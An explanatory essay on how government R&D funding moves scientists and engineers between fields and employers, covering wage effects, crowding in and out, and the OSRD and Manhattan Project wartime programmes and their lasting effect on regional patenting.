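# How government funding shapes where scientists and engineers work

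## How public money can move researchers, and why the effect is hard to measure

Research and development (R&D) is work that seeks new knowledge or turns knowledge into new products and processes. Most of its cost is researchers' pay, so a government that changes what it funds also changes, to some degree, who works on what. The change is usually slight, but a few times since 1940 a government has put so much money behind one technical goal that a large part of a country's scientists and engineers switched to different work. Large public programmes with one stated technical goal are called mission programmes. The famous American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Governments do some of this work in their own laboratories and pay universities or firms to do the rest, which is called extramural research.

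Private spending on R&D in the US has overtaken federal spending since the Apollo era. In 1964 the federal government spent more than two dollars on R&D for every dollar the private sector spent, according to the economist Clancy in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. By 1990 it spent about 75 cents, and by 2022 only 24 cents, with roughly $160 billion of federal money against $673 billion of private money. A US agency that wants a few thousand specialists quickly must now recruit mostly from a labour market that companies dominate, so its effect on where researchers work depends heavily on how those companies respond.

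### What draws a researcher to a funded field

The simplest way public money moves researchers is through higher pay. A government laboratory or publicly funded contractor offers them more than their current employer does, and some accept.

A grant, by contrast, is money for a project, usually won in competition and with no promise that the government will buy anything at the end. The winner typically keeps the same post at the same university and changes the subject of the work. Grants also pay students to work as research assistants. The Stanford economist Romer (2001) reported in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that, among American doctoral students supported mainly by federal money, the share working as research assistants rose from 55 to 63 percent between 1980 and 1995. The share on traineeships, which support a student's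 training rather than a professor's project, fell from 25 to 15 percent, and the share on fellowships stayed at about a tenth. An assistant works on whatever the professor's grant covers, whereas a student with a portable fellowship can take the money to another subject. An agency that funds projects therefore also shapes, intentionally or not, what the next generation specialises in.

Equipment and purchase contracts mainly affect firms. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical work on the subject and listed the ways a contract can lead a firm to do more research of its own. If an agency pays for a test facility and the fixed cost of assembling a specialised team, the firm's next project is cheaper. The staff also learn the latest science at public expense. A contract to develop a new kind of radar strongly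 suggests that the government will later want to buy radars, so the firm may hire engineers with its own money to prepare for the order. For a small company, the award can also reassure lenders.

Prestige is harder to value in money. The closest evidence comes from Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, which studied firms that let researchers publish and follow their own questions. Researchers value that freedom enough to accept lower pay, though the firms also gain earlier access to discoveries, which can push pay up. By the same reasoning, a programme with a celebrated goal and open publication should be able to recruit for less than the market rate, while a secret one should have to pay more unless patriotism or interest in the problem compensates for the secrecy.

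### Who moves, and what firms do next

People who join a funded field are either existing researchers who change subject or employer (redirection) or people who would not otherwise have done research (entry). Redirection can happen in months, but the work those researchers would have done is lost, and that loss seldom appears in any budget. Entry avoids this loss but is slow. Romer put the length of a doctorate alone at four to eight years after the first degree.

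Whether a move counts as redirection or entry depends on whether one is counting researchers in a single field or in the whole country. A chemist who switches to reactor design is an entrant to nuclear engineering, but was already part of the national research workforce, so at the national level the move is a redirection. A narrow field can therefore grow quickly without any increase in the country's total number of researchers.

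Firms and researchers in the same field tend to gather in one place because they benefit from being near each other. Economists call this clustering agglomeration. Because of it, a programme that builds laboratories in a particular town may determine where a field is concentrated even after the funding ends.

Public research spending can lead private employers to do less research or more. Economists call it crowding out when private research shrinks because public spending bids up wages or pays for work that firms would have funded themselves. They call it crowding in when private research grows because the government shares costs, trains people, creates knowledge or promises a market. Much of the case for crowding in depends on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people or firms who did not pay for it.

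In David and colleagues' model, a firm ranks its possible research projects by profitability and funds them in order until the expected return on the next one only just covers the cost of capital. A public contract can make projects more profitable or capital cheaper, so the firm funds more of them. A contract can also displace private spending. The firm may use public money for a project it would have funded anyway, and a rival without a contract may give up on the area because it expects the contractor to reach the market first. Across a whole economy, they report, public funding is more likely to increase private research spending, an effect called crowding in, when the public share of research is small, the supply of researchers responds readily to pay, the government awards more of the money as grants than as contracts, and returns fall only slowly as research expands.

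An earlier tally of about thirty studies leaned towards crowding in, where public funding increases private research spending. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (2022) later pooled the evidence statistically and found a small positive effect on average. But most such studies count dollars, which are an unreliable measure of research.

### Why new money can turn into higher pay

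*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) is the best-known statement of the difficulty. Its argument rests on two facts. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the elasticity of supply of researchers, which is the percentage rise in their number when their pay rises by one percent, is low in the short run because training takes years. When the government raises its research budget, agencies and contractors want more physicists, but there are hardly any more to hire, so employers bid against each other. Part of the new money therefore becomes higher pay for people who were already doing research.

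The last step affects private industry because pay rises for everyone with the same skills, including those at firms that receive no public money. In a passage from the paper quoted by the journalist Postrel in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), Goolsbee gives the example of electrical engineers. When federal spending raises their wages, a computer manufacturer without a federal contract has to pay more for the same research, so it can afford less of it. This crowds out private research even if the government never funds a project the manufacturer had planned.

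To test the argument, Goolsbee compared federal R&D spending from 1968 to 1994 with the wages of scientific workers in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Pay rose with federal spending, most clearly in occupations close to defence. The paper gives most attention to physicists and aeronautical engineers, and Postrel also lists mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those with large effects. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains. This contrast supports the argument, because a general boom in engineering pay would have raised civil engineers' pay too. Between 1980 and 1984, during the defence build-up, federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent as a share of national income. Romer reports estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers'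 pay by 5 percent.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they treat every extra dollar as extra research. The true effect would then still be about two-thirds to three-quarters of the usual estimate. Postrel wrote in her column that "most" of the money went to higher salaries, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract, which says "a significant fraction".

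Later studies using other data found the same effect. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004, as the government changed the share of researchers' wages it covered through the tax system. When that share rose by 10 percent (for example, from 20 to 22 percent of the wage), researchers' pay rose by about 2 percent at first and 2.4 percent in the long run. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found, using data from rich countries, that subsidies raised business spending on research by roughly 20 percent more than they raised research employment. Wolff and Reinthaler took the gap as a sign of higher wages.

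### A worked example

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, all in private jobs, and the state decides to hire 1,000. The elasticity of private demand is -0.5, so firms cut their research staff by 0.5 percent for each one percent rise in pay. In the first case, the elasticity of supply is 0.3.

The thousand people have to come from somewhere. Write *x* for the proportional rise in pay. Higher pay draws 10,000 × 0.3 × *x* new people into the field, and it leads firms to let go of 10,000 × 0.5 × *x*. Together these must make 1,000:

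10,000 × (0.3 + 0.5) × *x* = 1,000, so *x* = 0.125.

Pay rises by 12.5 percent. Of the thousand hires, 375 are new to the field and 625 come from firms. If the supply elasticity is 3 instead, the same calculation gives a pay rise of about 2.9 percent, with about 857 hires new to the field and 143 from firms.

| | Supply elasticity 0.3 | Supply elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pay | 12.5% | 2.9% |
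| Hires new to the field | 375 | 857 |
| Hires taken from firms | 625 | 143 |
| Rise in total number of researchers | 3.75% | 8.6% |
| Rise in total spending on their pay | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| Change in firms' spending on pay | +5.5% | +1.4% |

This is a linear approximation. With constant-elasticity curves, pay would rise by about 13.5 percent in the first case, so the error is small compared with the difference between the columns.

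In the bottom row, which uses the low supply elasticity, firms have lost 625 researchers, a sixteenth of their staff, yet they spend 5.5 percent more on research pay than before because each remaining researcher costs more. An economist with only the spending figures would see public and private R&D rising together and might well report crowding in. David and colleagues warn of this gap between spending and real research.

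### How quickly supply responds

A great deal therefore depends on the supply elasticity, and the evidence on it is mixed. In the short run it is surely low. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering differs from most labour markets because the curriculum is long and highly prescribed and firms cannot easily find substitutes for the skills, so a rise in demand first raises wages. Students respond to the high wages but graduate together some years later, when the shortage may have passed. Pay then falls, enrolment drops, and the cycle can start again.

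Over a decade, the response can be large. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* examines American petroleum engineering, where a generation was retiring in the early 2000s just as oil prices and exploration rose sharply. Starting salaries jumped, and the number of graduates rose fourfold between 2003 and 2013, with US students accounting for almost all of the increase. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, fitted a model of career choice to data for the whole American profession and found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. But petroleum engineering is a small field, and a student who chooses it over civil engineering does not increase the country's total number of engineers.

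Romer had looked at the total and was less hopeful. The number of American first degrees in engineering was the same in 1995 as in 1981, and the number in computer science was about the same, even though the personal computer and the internet had arrived in between. Immigration did respond. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to around 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

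### Paying for training instead

Romer's policy argument treats total research spending as the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage, *E* = *N* × *w*, where only an increase in *N* leads to more discoveries. Tax credits and research grants to firms raise the demand for researchers. If *N* is fixed, all the extra spending goes to higher wages, even if officials design the subsidy well and firms spend it all on research.

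Defenders of such subsidies can reply that research needs equipment as well as people. Romer answered that the government should then subsidise equipment, which made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending, and save the rest. Defenders might also argue that officials steer scarce researchers to better projects than the market would, but Romer noted that even strong supporters of the programmes hesitate to claim this. The strongest reply is that the supply of researchers does respond in the long run. Romer pointed to universities as an obstacle to that response. Of white students entering American colleges, 12 percent planned to major in natural science and 9 percent in engineering, but only 8 and 5 percent of graduates had those degrees. Science departments graded harder. In a sample of selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an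 A or a B, against 85 percent in English. Students also could not easily find out what scientists earned. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, and none supplied the distribution of its graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information in the application packet.

The remedy was to subsidise supply. Romer proposed three programmes as illustrations:

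- Training grants to colleges that increased their science and engineering degrees, at about $1 billion a year. That came to some $10,000 for each of the 100,000 extra degrees a year needed to raise the share of 24-year-old citizens with such a degree from 5.4 to 8 percent.
- National exams in undergraduate science, so that colleges could not collect the money by relabelling or diluting degrees.
- Portable fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, for about 50,000 people at a time, at another $1 billion a year. The government would offer them by lottery to promising school leavers, which would let it check whether they changed anyone's career.

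Britain was the evidence that a country could move this fast: its share had gone from 2.9 percent in 1975 to 8.5 percent.

Romer's disagreement with Ryoo and Rosen is partly about time. If students watch career prospects closely, a subsidy to demand will eventually bring in new people, which weakens Romer's case. But until then the government pays existing researchers more, and a mission programme with a deadline may end before the newcomers graduate. Romer's figures also show a problem with training more researchers. Between the early 1980s and 1995, the number of recent science and engineering doctorates working in American universities rose from 17,000 to 23,000, while the number in faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. All the extra people were in postdoctoral and other temporary posts. Romer thought more people should be trained for industry, since universities had no room for them.

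### Separating cause from correlation

To measure the effect of public money, we need to know what researchers and firms would have done without it. That is hard to know because governments fund fields that are already promising. Once biologists had enzymes that could cut DNA at chosen points, both agencies and companies had good reason to spend on gene-splicing. David and colleagues use this example, along with fibre optics and high-temperature superconductors, to show how public and private money can rise together when neither causes the other. Comparing firms is hard for a similar reason, since agencies give contracts to companies that are good at a certain kind of research and would have spent their own money on it anyway. Some companies also do the research before the award to help them win it, so comparing their spending before and after the contract misses part of their response.

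The choice of firms can reverse a study's result. In one of the earliest studies, from 1957, David Blank and George Stigler compared 1,564 American manufacturers and found that those with public contracts had proportionally fewer scientists on private research, which looks like crowding out. When they looked only at firms that did some R&D, the effect almost disappeared. Among firms with more than 5,000 employees, they found signs of crowding in.

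Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which funding changes for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects, so that they can separate its effects from other causes. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses rigidities in how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reviews applications. These rigidities gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, and an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private patents. Enrico Moretti and two co-authors used the jump in military research after 2001, which followed from terrorism and war. According to a summary of their 2019 draft by the Washington think tank ITIF (2019), 10 percent more public defence R&D raised private R&D by 4.3 percent. Other researchers, whose work Clancy describes, compare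 small firms that barely won a government grant with firms that barely lost.

Comparing winners and losers of public funding isolates its effects about as well as the subject allows, but it cannot detect the effect on wages. Both hire in the same labour market, so if public money has raised engineers' wages, both pay the higher rate and the comparison does not show the increase. To detect it, economists have to compare whole occupations or countries, which gives them far fewer cases and more possible explanations for each. They cannot compare the United States of 1965 with one that narrowly decided against Apollo, so the evidence for programmes of that size is mostly wage records, head counts and historians' accounts of who went where.

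## The Manhattan Project and American wartime research, 1940 to 1945

The largest sudden increase in research funding in American history began in the summer of 1940. Until then, the federal government had paid for hardly any research at universities or firms outside agriculture. Industry and private foundations, especially Rockefeller and Carnegie, funded most academic work. Many professors preferred this because they feared public money would distort their choice of subjects and limit their freedom. The Army and Navy had their own laboratories, which worked largely apart from the rest of American science.

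By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists had taken part in government war research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) takes these figures from Irvin Stewart, the secretary of the agency that ran the work, who used the directory *American Men of Science* to decide who counted as "top". The figures count anyone who took part in some way, so they may include professors who only advised a committee as well as those who had left home to build radars. Even so, the programme had in about sixteen months reached more of the best people in a science than any earlier American programme.

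### Buying research by contract

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) started as a one-page proposal. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took it to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, with the support of the presidents of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences. France was collapsing, and they thought the American military was far behind in new weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and on 27 June he formally created the NDRC with Bush as chair. The committee had eight members and no other staff.

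At their first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to pay universities and firms for research instead of doing it themselves. During the First World War the government had pulled scientists out of their laboratories, which disrupted the laboratories. Contracts allowed many scientists to stay where they were and change only the problem they worked on. The committee spent the summer asking universities what staff and equipment they had. It compiled the answers into a list, nicknamed "the Bible", which it used for the rest of the war. Within a year it had signed more than 200 contracts.

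In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and made Bush its director. OSRD could pay for development as well as research, it had a medical branch, and Congress funded it directly. Its budget went from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. By the middle of 1946 it had spent about $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Gross and Sampat put this at ten to a hundred times what the federal government had been investing in research. A summary of their earlier work, NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, puts the increase much lower, at somewhat more than double previous federal spending on science. The two probably count earlier spending differently. At its peak OSRD employed only about 1,500 people, while tens of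 thousands of scientists worked on its contracts.

The contracts were loose by later standards. Each specified a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project within a week, and contractors usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed. Most contracts ran for a short period, such as six months, with an informal understanding that good work would continue. OSRD also paid overheads, which was new, so universities did not lose money by taking part.

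Bush's committee chose contractors for speed and quality and accepted that this would concentrate the money. MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 percent of the total, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) received 17 percent, almost all of it for rockets and guided missiles. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent, and the ten largest industrial contractors received 12.5 percent. Western Electric, the largest of the industrial contractors, received $15.2 million. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected during the war that a handful of universities and big companies were getting nearly everything, and proposed a peacetime science agency that would spread funds across the country.

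### What firms gave up, and what they refused

OSRD needed companies' engineers as well as their factories, but several firms refused to sign the first version of its contract, which let the government decide who would own any patent. Stewart thought they had a point, because the committee was asking them to take their best people off their own problems, assign them to the government's at cost, and accept that a competitor might get a licence to the result. After long negotiations, the committee offered new terms that gave the firm the first right to patent an invention and the government a free licence to use it for defence. OSRD kept the older terms, which gave the government ownership, mainly for medical research, atomic research and the big new laboratories it had paid for itself.

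So firms postponed some of their own research to take part in the war effort, and the patent clause partly compensated them. Nobody seems to have measured how much research they postponed. Firms also gained expertise from the work. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry swapped technical staff with the radar laboratory at MIT, and manufacturers sent engineers there to learn about the devices they were going to produce. An engineer who spent a year on radar might return knowing more about microwaves than anyone the company could have hired in 1940.

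Penicillin gives the clearest sign of public research holding back private investment. OSRD's medical branch backed both growing the drug in mould and making it synthetically. It asked drug companies to develop mould production at their own expense, and they did, out of patriotism, rivalry and concern for their reputations. When the government then wanted them to build large plants, some reportedly hesitated, because a successful synthetic process would have made the plants worthless. The prospect of a publicly funded breakthrough had apparently discouraged private investment for a while, a form of crowding out that worked through companies' expectations rather than higher wages. The synthetic programme failed during the war, but mould production succeeded, and the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

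### From uranium research to the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb began as a small item in this portfolio. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to look into uranium fission. The president appointed a committee, which the NDRC took over in 1940. The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. Even after an outside panel of physicists recommended a much stronger effort, the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

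Work on the bomb grew quickly after October 1941, when Bush reported to Roosevelt that a bomb might be feasible and Roosevelt said to proceed. OSRD grouped the work at three universities. At Columbia, Harold Urey's teams tried to separate the fissile form of uranium by gaseous diffusion and by centrifuge, and at Berkeley, Ernest Lawrence's team tried to do it with magnets. Arthur Compton's group at Chicago worked on chain reactions and plutonium. By May 1942 there were five possible ways to make bomb material, and no one could tell which would work. The scientists proposed that the Army build pilot plants for all five before any had been proved. On 2 December 1942 the Chicago group achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Their experimental pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so the remaining problem was mostly one of industrial scale.

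On 1 May 1943 OSRD handed its atomic contracts to the Army Corps of Engineers, whose Manhattan Project General Leslie Groves was already running. By then OSRD had written more than 100 contracts, worth about $19 million, with nearly 50 contractors. The Army spent about a hundred times as much. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the project had cost two billion dollars, employment had peaked at 125,000 during construction, and more than 65,000 people were still running the plants.

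Few of those people were scientists. Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the official history of the atomic programme, breaks down roughly $1.9 billion of spending to the end of 1945. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took about $1.2 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, took $74 million, or about 4 percent. The Manhattan Project cost nearly four times as much as all of OSRD's work, but most of the money paid for buildings, machinery, construction workers and plant operators. OSRD probably did more to change what scientists worked on.

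Refugees supplied some of the scarcest skills. Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy in 1938, led the construction of the Chicago pile. Hans Bethe, who had lost a university post in Germany in 1933, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In Britain, security rules kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism, out of radar research, so they worked on fission instead. In 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of separated uranium. The refugees increased the number of scientists available to the American programme. Other countries had trained them, and American universities could not have trained others like them in time, since a doctorate alone would have taken most of the war.

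### The Radiation Laboratory

The radar programme shows more clearly how OSRD staffed a new field. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard brought America the cavity magnetron, a device that produced powerful microwaves and made compact, precise radar possible. NDRC set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise the work. Boston was not then a centre of the electronics industry, but MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to an airport and the sea for tests. Bush and another member of the committee also had close ties to MIT, which Gross and Sampat think may have helped.

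Work started on 10 November 1940 with about twenty scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. The contract came months later. Bush and the committee's other leaders had found the first recruits largely through people they knew. By January the group was testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings. The staff eventually reached about 4,000, mostly physicists and electrical engineers. They came from universities and companies around the country and included professors, students and recent graduates.

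Someone suggested dividing the Radiation Laboratory's work among several universities because the laboratory had grown too big. NDRC refused, arguing that this would slow the work and make secrecy harder. It did move work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard under Frederick Terman of Stanford, where the staff peaked at about 800. By 1945 the Radiation Laboratory had supported research on more than 100 radar systems, and the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar equipment, nearly thirty times what OSRD paid MIT.

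Almost all the people who joined wartime research were redirected from other work or study. The United States had few radar specialists in 1940, and academic physicists led most of the big programmes. Their universities lost teachers as well as students who would otherwise have been finishing degrees.

### Recruiting in wartime

In peacetime, an employer who suddenly wants several thousand physicists has to raise pay, as the previous section's worked example showed. During the war, OSRD had other ways to attract them. The country drafted more than ten million men, and OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments for its own employees and those of its contractors. For a young engineer, a job that came with a deferment must have been worth much more than its salary. Many scientists also had friends or relatives at the front, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official,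 later wrote that people "outdo themselves" in those circumstances. Patriotism also helped make up for the secrecy of the work.

OSRD's leaders still found staff harder to get than money, and they ranked projects partly to decide which ones would get the best scientists. Radar, fission and penicillin ranked near the top. Bush put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because the bomb was more likely to be ready in time for use in the war. Military laboratories and other government research groups competed with OSRD for the same people throughout the war, but officials settled much of this competition by setting priorities instead of leaving employers to outbid each other on salary.

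Secrecy also limited what researchers could learn from each other. OSRD's divisions shared only what the work required. The Patent Office could withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, and it did so for more than 11,000 applications during the war. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that affected firms moved their patenting into other technologies. The shift lasted until at least 1960, even though the Patent Office cancelled the secrecy orders all at once when the war ended. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions. A few years of secrecy seem to have turned companies away from some of the subjects the government cared about most.

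### Where people went in 1945 and 1946

OSRD was always meant to be temporary, and Bush wound it down when the war ended. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945. Many of the scientists who had come to the wartime laboratories left, though some stayed nearby. DuBridge became president of Caltech, Terman went back to Stanford, Bethe returned to Cornell, and Fermi took a chair at Chicago.

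The institutions outlasted their wartime staffing. Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which had developed a radar fuse for shells, still operate, as do most of the atomic laboratories' successors. OSRD passed its remaining contracts to other agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, the NIH took over medical research, and the armed services took over weapons research. Some of these agencies kept OSRD's patent terms and its practice of paying overheads. Bush had wanted a single foundation for basic research, and Kilgore a more egalitarian one, but Congress argued until 1950 before creating the National Science Foundation. By then the foundation was small compared with the agencies that had their own missions, and those agencies funded the postwar growth of physics.

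### Measuring the effect on invention

Gross and Sampat also tried to measure how the wartime contracts affected American invention over the following decades. Their study, *America, Jump-started*, appeared as a working paper in 2020 and in the *American Economic Review* in December 2023. They collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, which went to 461 contractors and produced 7,910 inventions. After adding patents from the Manhattan Project and other sources, they counted 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

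Their unit of comparison is a cluster, by which they mean one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting in each year from 1930 to 1970 using an equation of this form:

ln(patents in cluster *i* in year *t*) = *β*ₜ × ln(OSRD share in cluster *i*) + *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + error

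The term *α*ᵢ controls for anything permanent about a cluster, such as having a good university, and *δ*ₜ controls for anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. The coefficient *β*ₜ then measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead of the others by year *t*. If OSRD had picked places that were already growing faster, *β*ₜ would have been rising before 1940.

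The gap in patenting between clusters with higher and lower shares of Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) work was steady before 1940. It jumped during the war as OSRD inventions reached the Patent Office, fell back when the war ended, and then grew for more than two decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had 20 percent more patents by 1960 than the pre-war gap between them would predict, and 30 percent more by 1970. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), which summarises the study's last revision before publication, gives the same 30 percent figure.

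In a second comparison, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with no OSRD patents. The 2022 revision also gives 60 percent for the top quarter of funded clusters. The two figures may describe the same estimate, since a difference of 0.47 in natural logarithms is an increase of 60 percent. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), the published article, describes the effects as lasting until at least the 1970s.

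Middlesex is the extreme case. Communications patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back nearly to their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times the pre-war figure. But the national result holds when Gross and Sampat exclude Massachusetts, California, New York and New Jersey. The effect came mainly from electrical and electronic technology, where doubling the OSRD share was associated with a 40 percent gain. It came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and wartime contracts did little for the rest.

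How strongly this suggests causation depends on why OSRD spent its money where it did. Gross and Sampat argue that Bush chose projects by whether they would help win the war, so the choice of technologies depended little on their commercial prospects. This argument is persuasive for proximity fuses but weaker for electronics, which had great commercial prospects and might have taken off in the same places without a war. OSRD also deliberately chose the most capable researchers. The places where they worked were already ahead before 1940 but were not pulling further ahead, which supports a causal interpretation. However, a boom in electronics, whatever started it, could still have favoured those places after 1945.

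### Agglomeration or continued federal money

OSRD stopped spending in the mid-1940s, yet the gap kept widening until at least 1970. Gross and Sampat found that most of the growth came from patents that did not cite OSRD patents, and from organisations that had never held one. They found little evidence that the growth came from contractors building on their wartime work. Researchers from the MIT and Harvard radar laboratories do not account for it either. This fits with Gross's finding on secrecy orders. If the orders pushed some wartime inventors' firms into other subjects, newcomers would have had to supply much of the later growth.

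Gross and Sampat also tested whether continued federal funding after the war could explain the effect of OSRD. The Cold War brought heavy defence spending on radar, missiles and electronics, often in the same places. They calculated the share of each cluster's post-war patents that the government had funded and controlled for it, letting its effect differ from year to year. The estimated effect of OSRD did not change. It was also similar across clusters with no government-funded patents after the war, those with a below-median share and those with an above-median share.

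They therefore credit agglomeration, which several patterns support. Firms already in the cluster patented more, companies working on the same technology elsewhere moved research there, local companies working on other technologies joined in, and new firms appeared. The largest local patentee's share of patents fell, so former company towns came to have many inventors. Patents also cited local patents more often. By the late 1960s, the share of later citations that came from within the same cluster had risen by about a quarter, or one percentage point, from an average of only 4 percent.

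The test of federal money has a weakness, however, because it adjusts for the government's share of patents. The same study finds that government-funded and private patents grew at similar rates in the OSRD clusters after the war. If both double, the share stays the same, even though there is twice as much federally funded invention. If defence contracts stimulated private research, private patents would rise in step with public ones, and adjusting for the share would miss the federal contribution. The clusters with no government-funded patents provide a better test, and the effect appears there too. But a firm can depend on military orders without ever taking out a federally funded patent, and these data don't include purchases of radar sets and electronic parts. Counties with more OSRD patents were also more likely to host federally funded research centres after the war, and such a centre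 could support local companies in technologies where it patented nothing.

Agglomeration is supposed to work partly through engineers taking knowledge to new employers. Gross and Sampat inferred this from where patents appear, because the records for this period were too poor to follow people from job to job. They found no effect on the number of doctorates that local universities awarded.

The evidence suggests that a cluster could keep growing without a stream of federally funded inventions of its own. It does not show that federal money was unnecessary, because every cluster in the study grew up in a country that was spending heavily on defence electronics. Gross and Sampat write that the growth benefited from later federal research without depending on it. In the abstract of the 2022 revision, they attributed the effects to agglomeration "rather than sustained public R&D investment".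 In the abstract of the published article, they omit this contrast and credit agglomerative forces and growth from within the clusters.

### National gains and local ones

Heavily funded clusters may also have grown at the expense of others. Clusters with little OSRD money patented less after the war, and Gross and Sampat think some research moved from them to the heavily funded ones. Their method measures the gap between clusters. If a company moves its laboratory from a lightly funded cluster in Ohio to a heavily funded one in Massachusetts, patenting falls in the first and rises in the second, so the gap widens even though the national total of inventions stays the same.

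The results for jobs have the same limitation. In the electrical industries, places that had taken part in OSRD research had about 90 percent more employment in 1980 than places that had not, and a doubling of the OSRD share was associated with more than a doubling of employment. In the 2020 version of the study, which measured this differently, the gap was 60 to 65 percent for the 1970s. The employment estimates deserve less weight than the patent results because they changed so much between versions, and particularly because the employment data do not go back before the war, so the gap could reflect earlier differences.

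Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France to see whether American invention had changed direction. For 131 classes of technology, they measured how American patenting changed from before the war to after it, then compared classes that OSRD had funded heavily with classes it had not funded. They did the same for the British and French patent offices and subtracted one result from the other. This removes the effects of a worldwide boom in electronics, which would have raised patenting in all three countries, and of general war damage in Britain and France, which would have lowered patenting there in every class.

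After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded quarter of classes was over 40 percent higher than this comparison would predict, and by 1970 the gap was more than 50 percent. The effect was larger still in a comparison of American and foreign inventors at the US Patent Office. American inventors may have lost a little ground in classes with only light OSRD funding. That would suggest a national redirection of effort, with some of the extra work in electronics replacing work in other subjects.

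The foreign comparison is good evidence that American invention turned towards electronics and communications for reasons particular to the United States, but weaker evidence that the war was the reason. American defence agencies kept paying for the same technologies through the 1950s and 1960s, on a scale that Britain and France could not match, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of that spending from the effects of the five years of OSRD.

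### Where the wartime model applies

People have since called for new Manhattan Projects for cancer, clean energy, Covid-19 vaccines and, more recently, AI. Gross and Sampat are wary of these calls. They largely agree with the economists David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who argued earlier that the Manhattan Project and Apollo addressed unusual problems. Each had one defined technical goal and one customer, the government, which would use the result itself and did not have to persuade anyone to buy it. Research on climate change, by contrast, has to serve millions of users with different needs, many of whom have already paid for equipment that a new technology would replace.

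Gross and Sampat consider OSRD as a whole a closer match for some modern problems than the Manhattan Project, because it ran dozens of programmes for several military users and often had to change how those users worked. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat 2023) argues that the American response to Covid-19 did well on vaccines but had no comparable effort for diagnostics, treatments or school safety, and nobody responsible for noticing the gaps. They still see limits to the OSRD model, since private companies and individuals would have to put most climate and pandemic measures into practice, politics is more divided, and climate policy needs far more international coordination than the wartime Allies managed. Research is also much more dispersed now, with nearly 300 research universities and thousands of firms in the United States, whereas OSRD could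 choose among dozens of capable universities and hundreds of firms.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat said that large programmes tied to particular places can widen regional inequality even when they promote innovation. Sampat thinks the evidence favours Kilgore on this point, but cannot say whether spreading the contracts more widely would have slowed the war effort.

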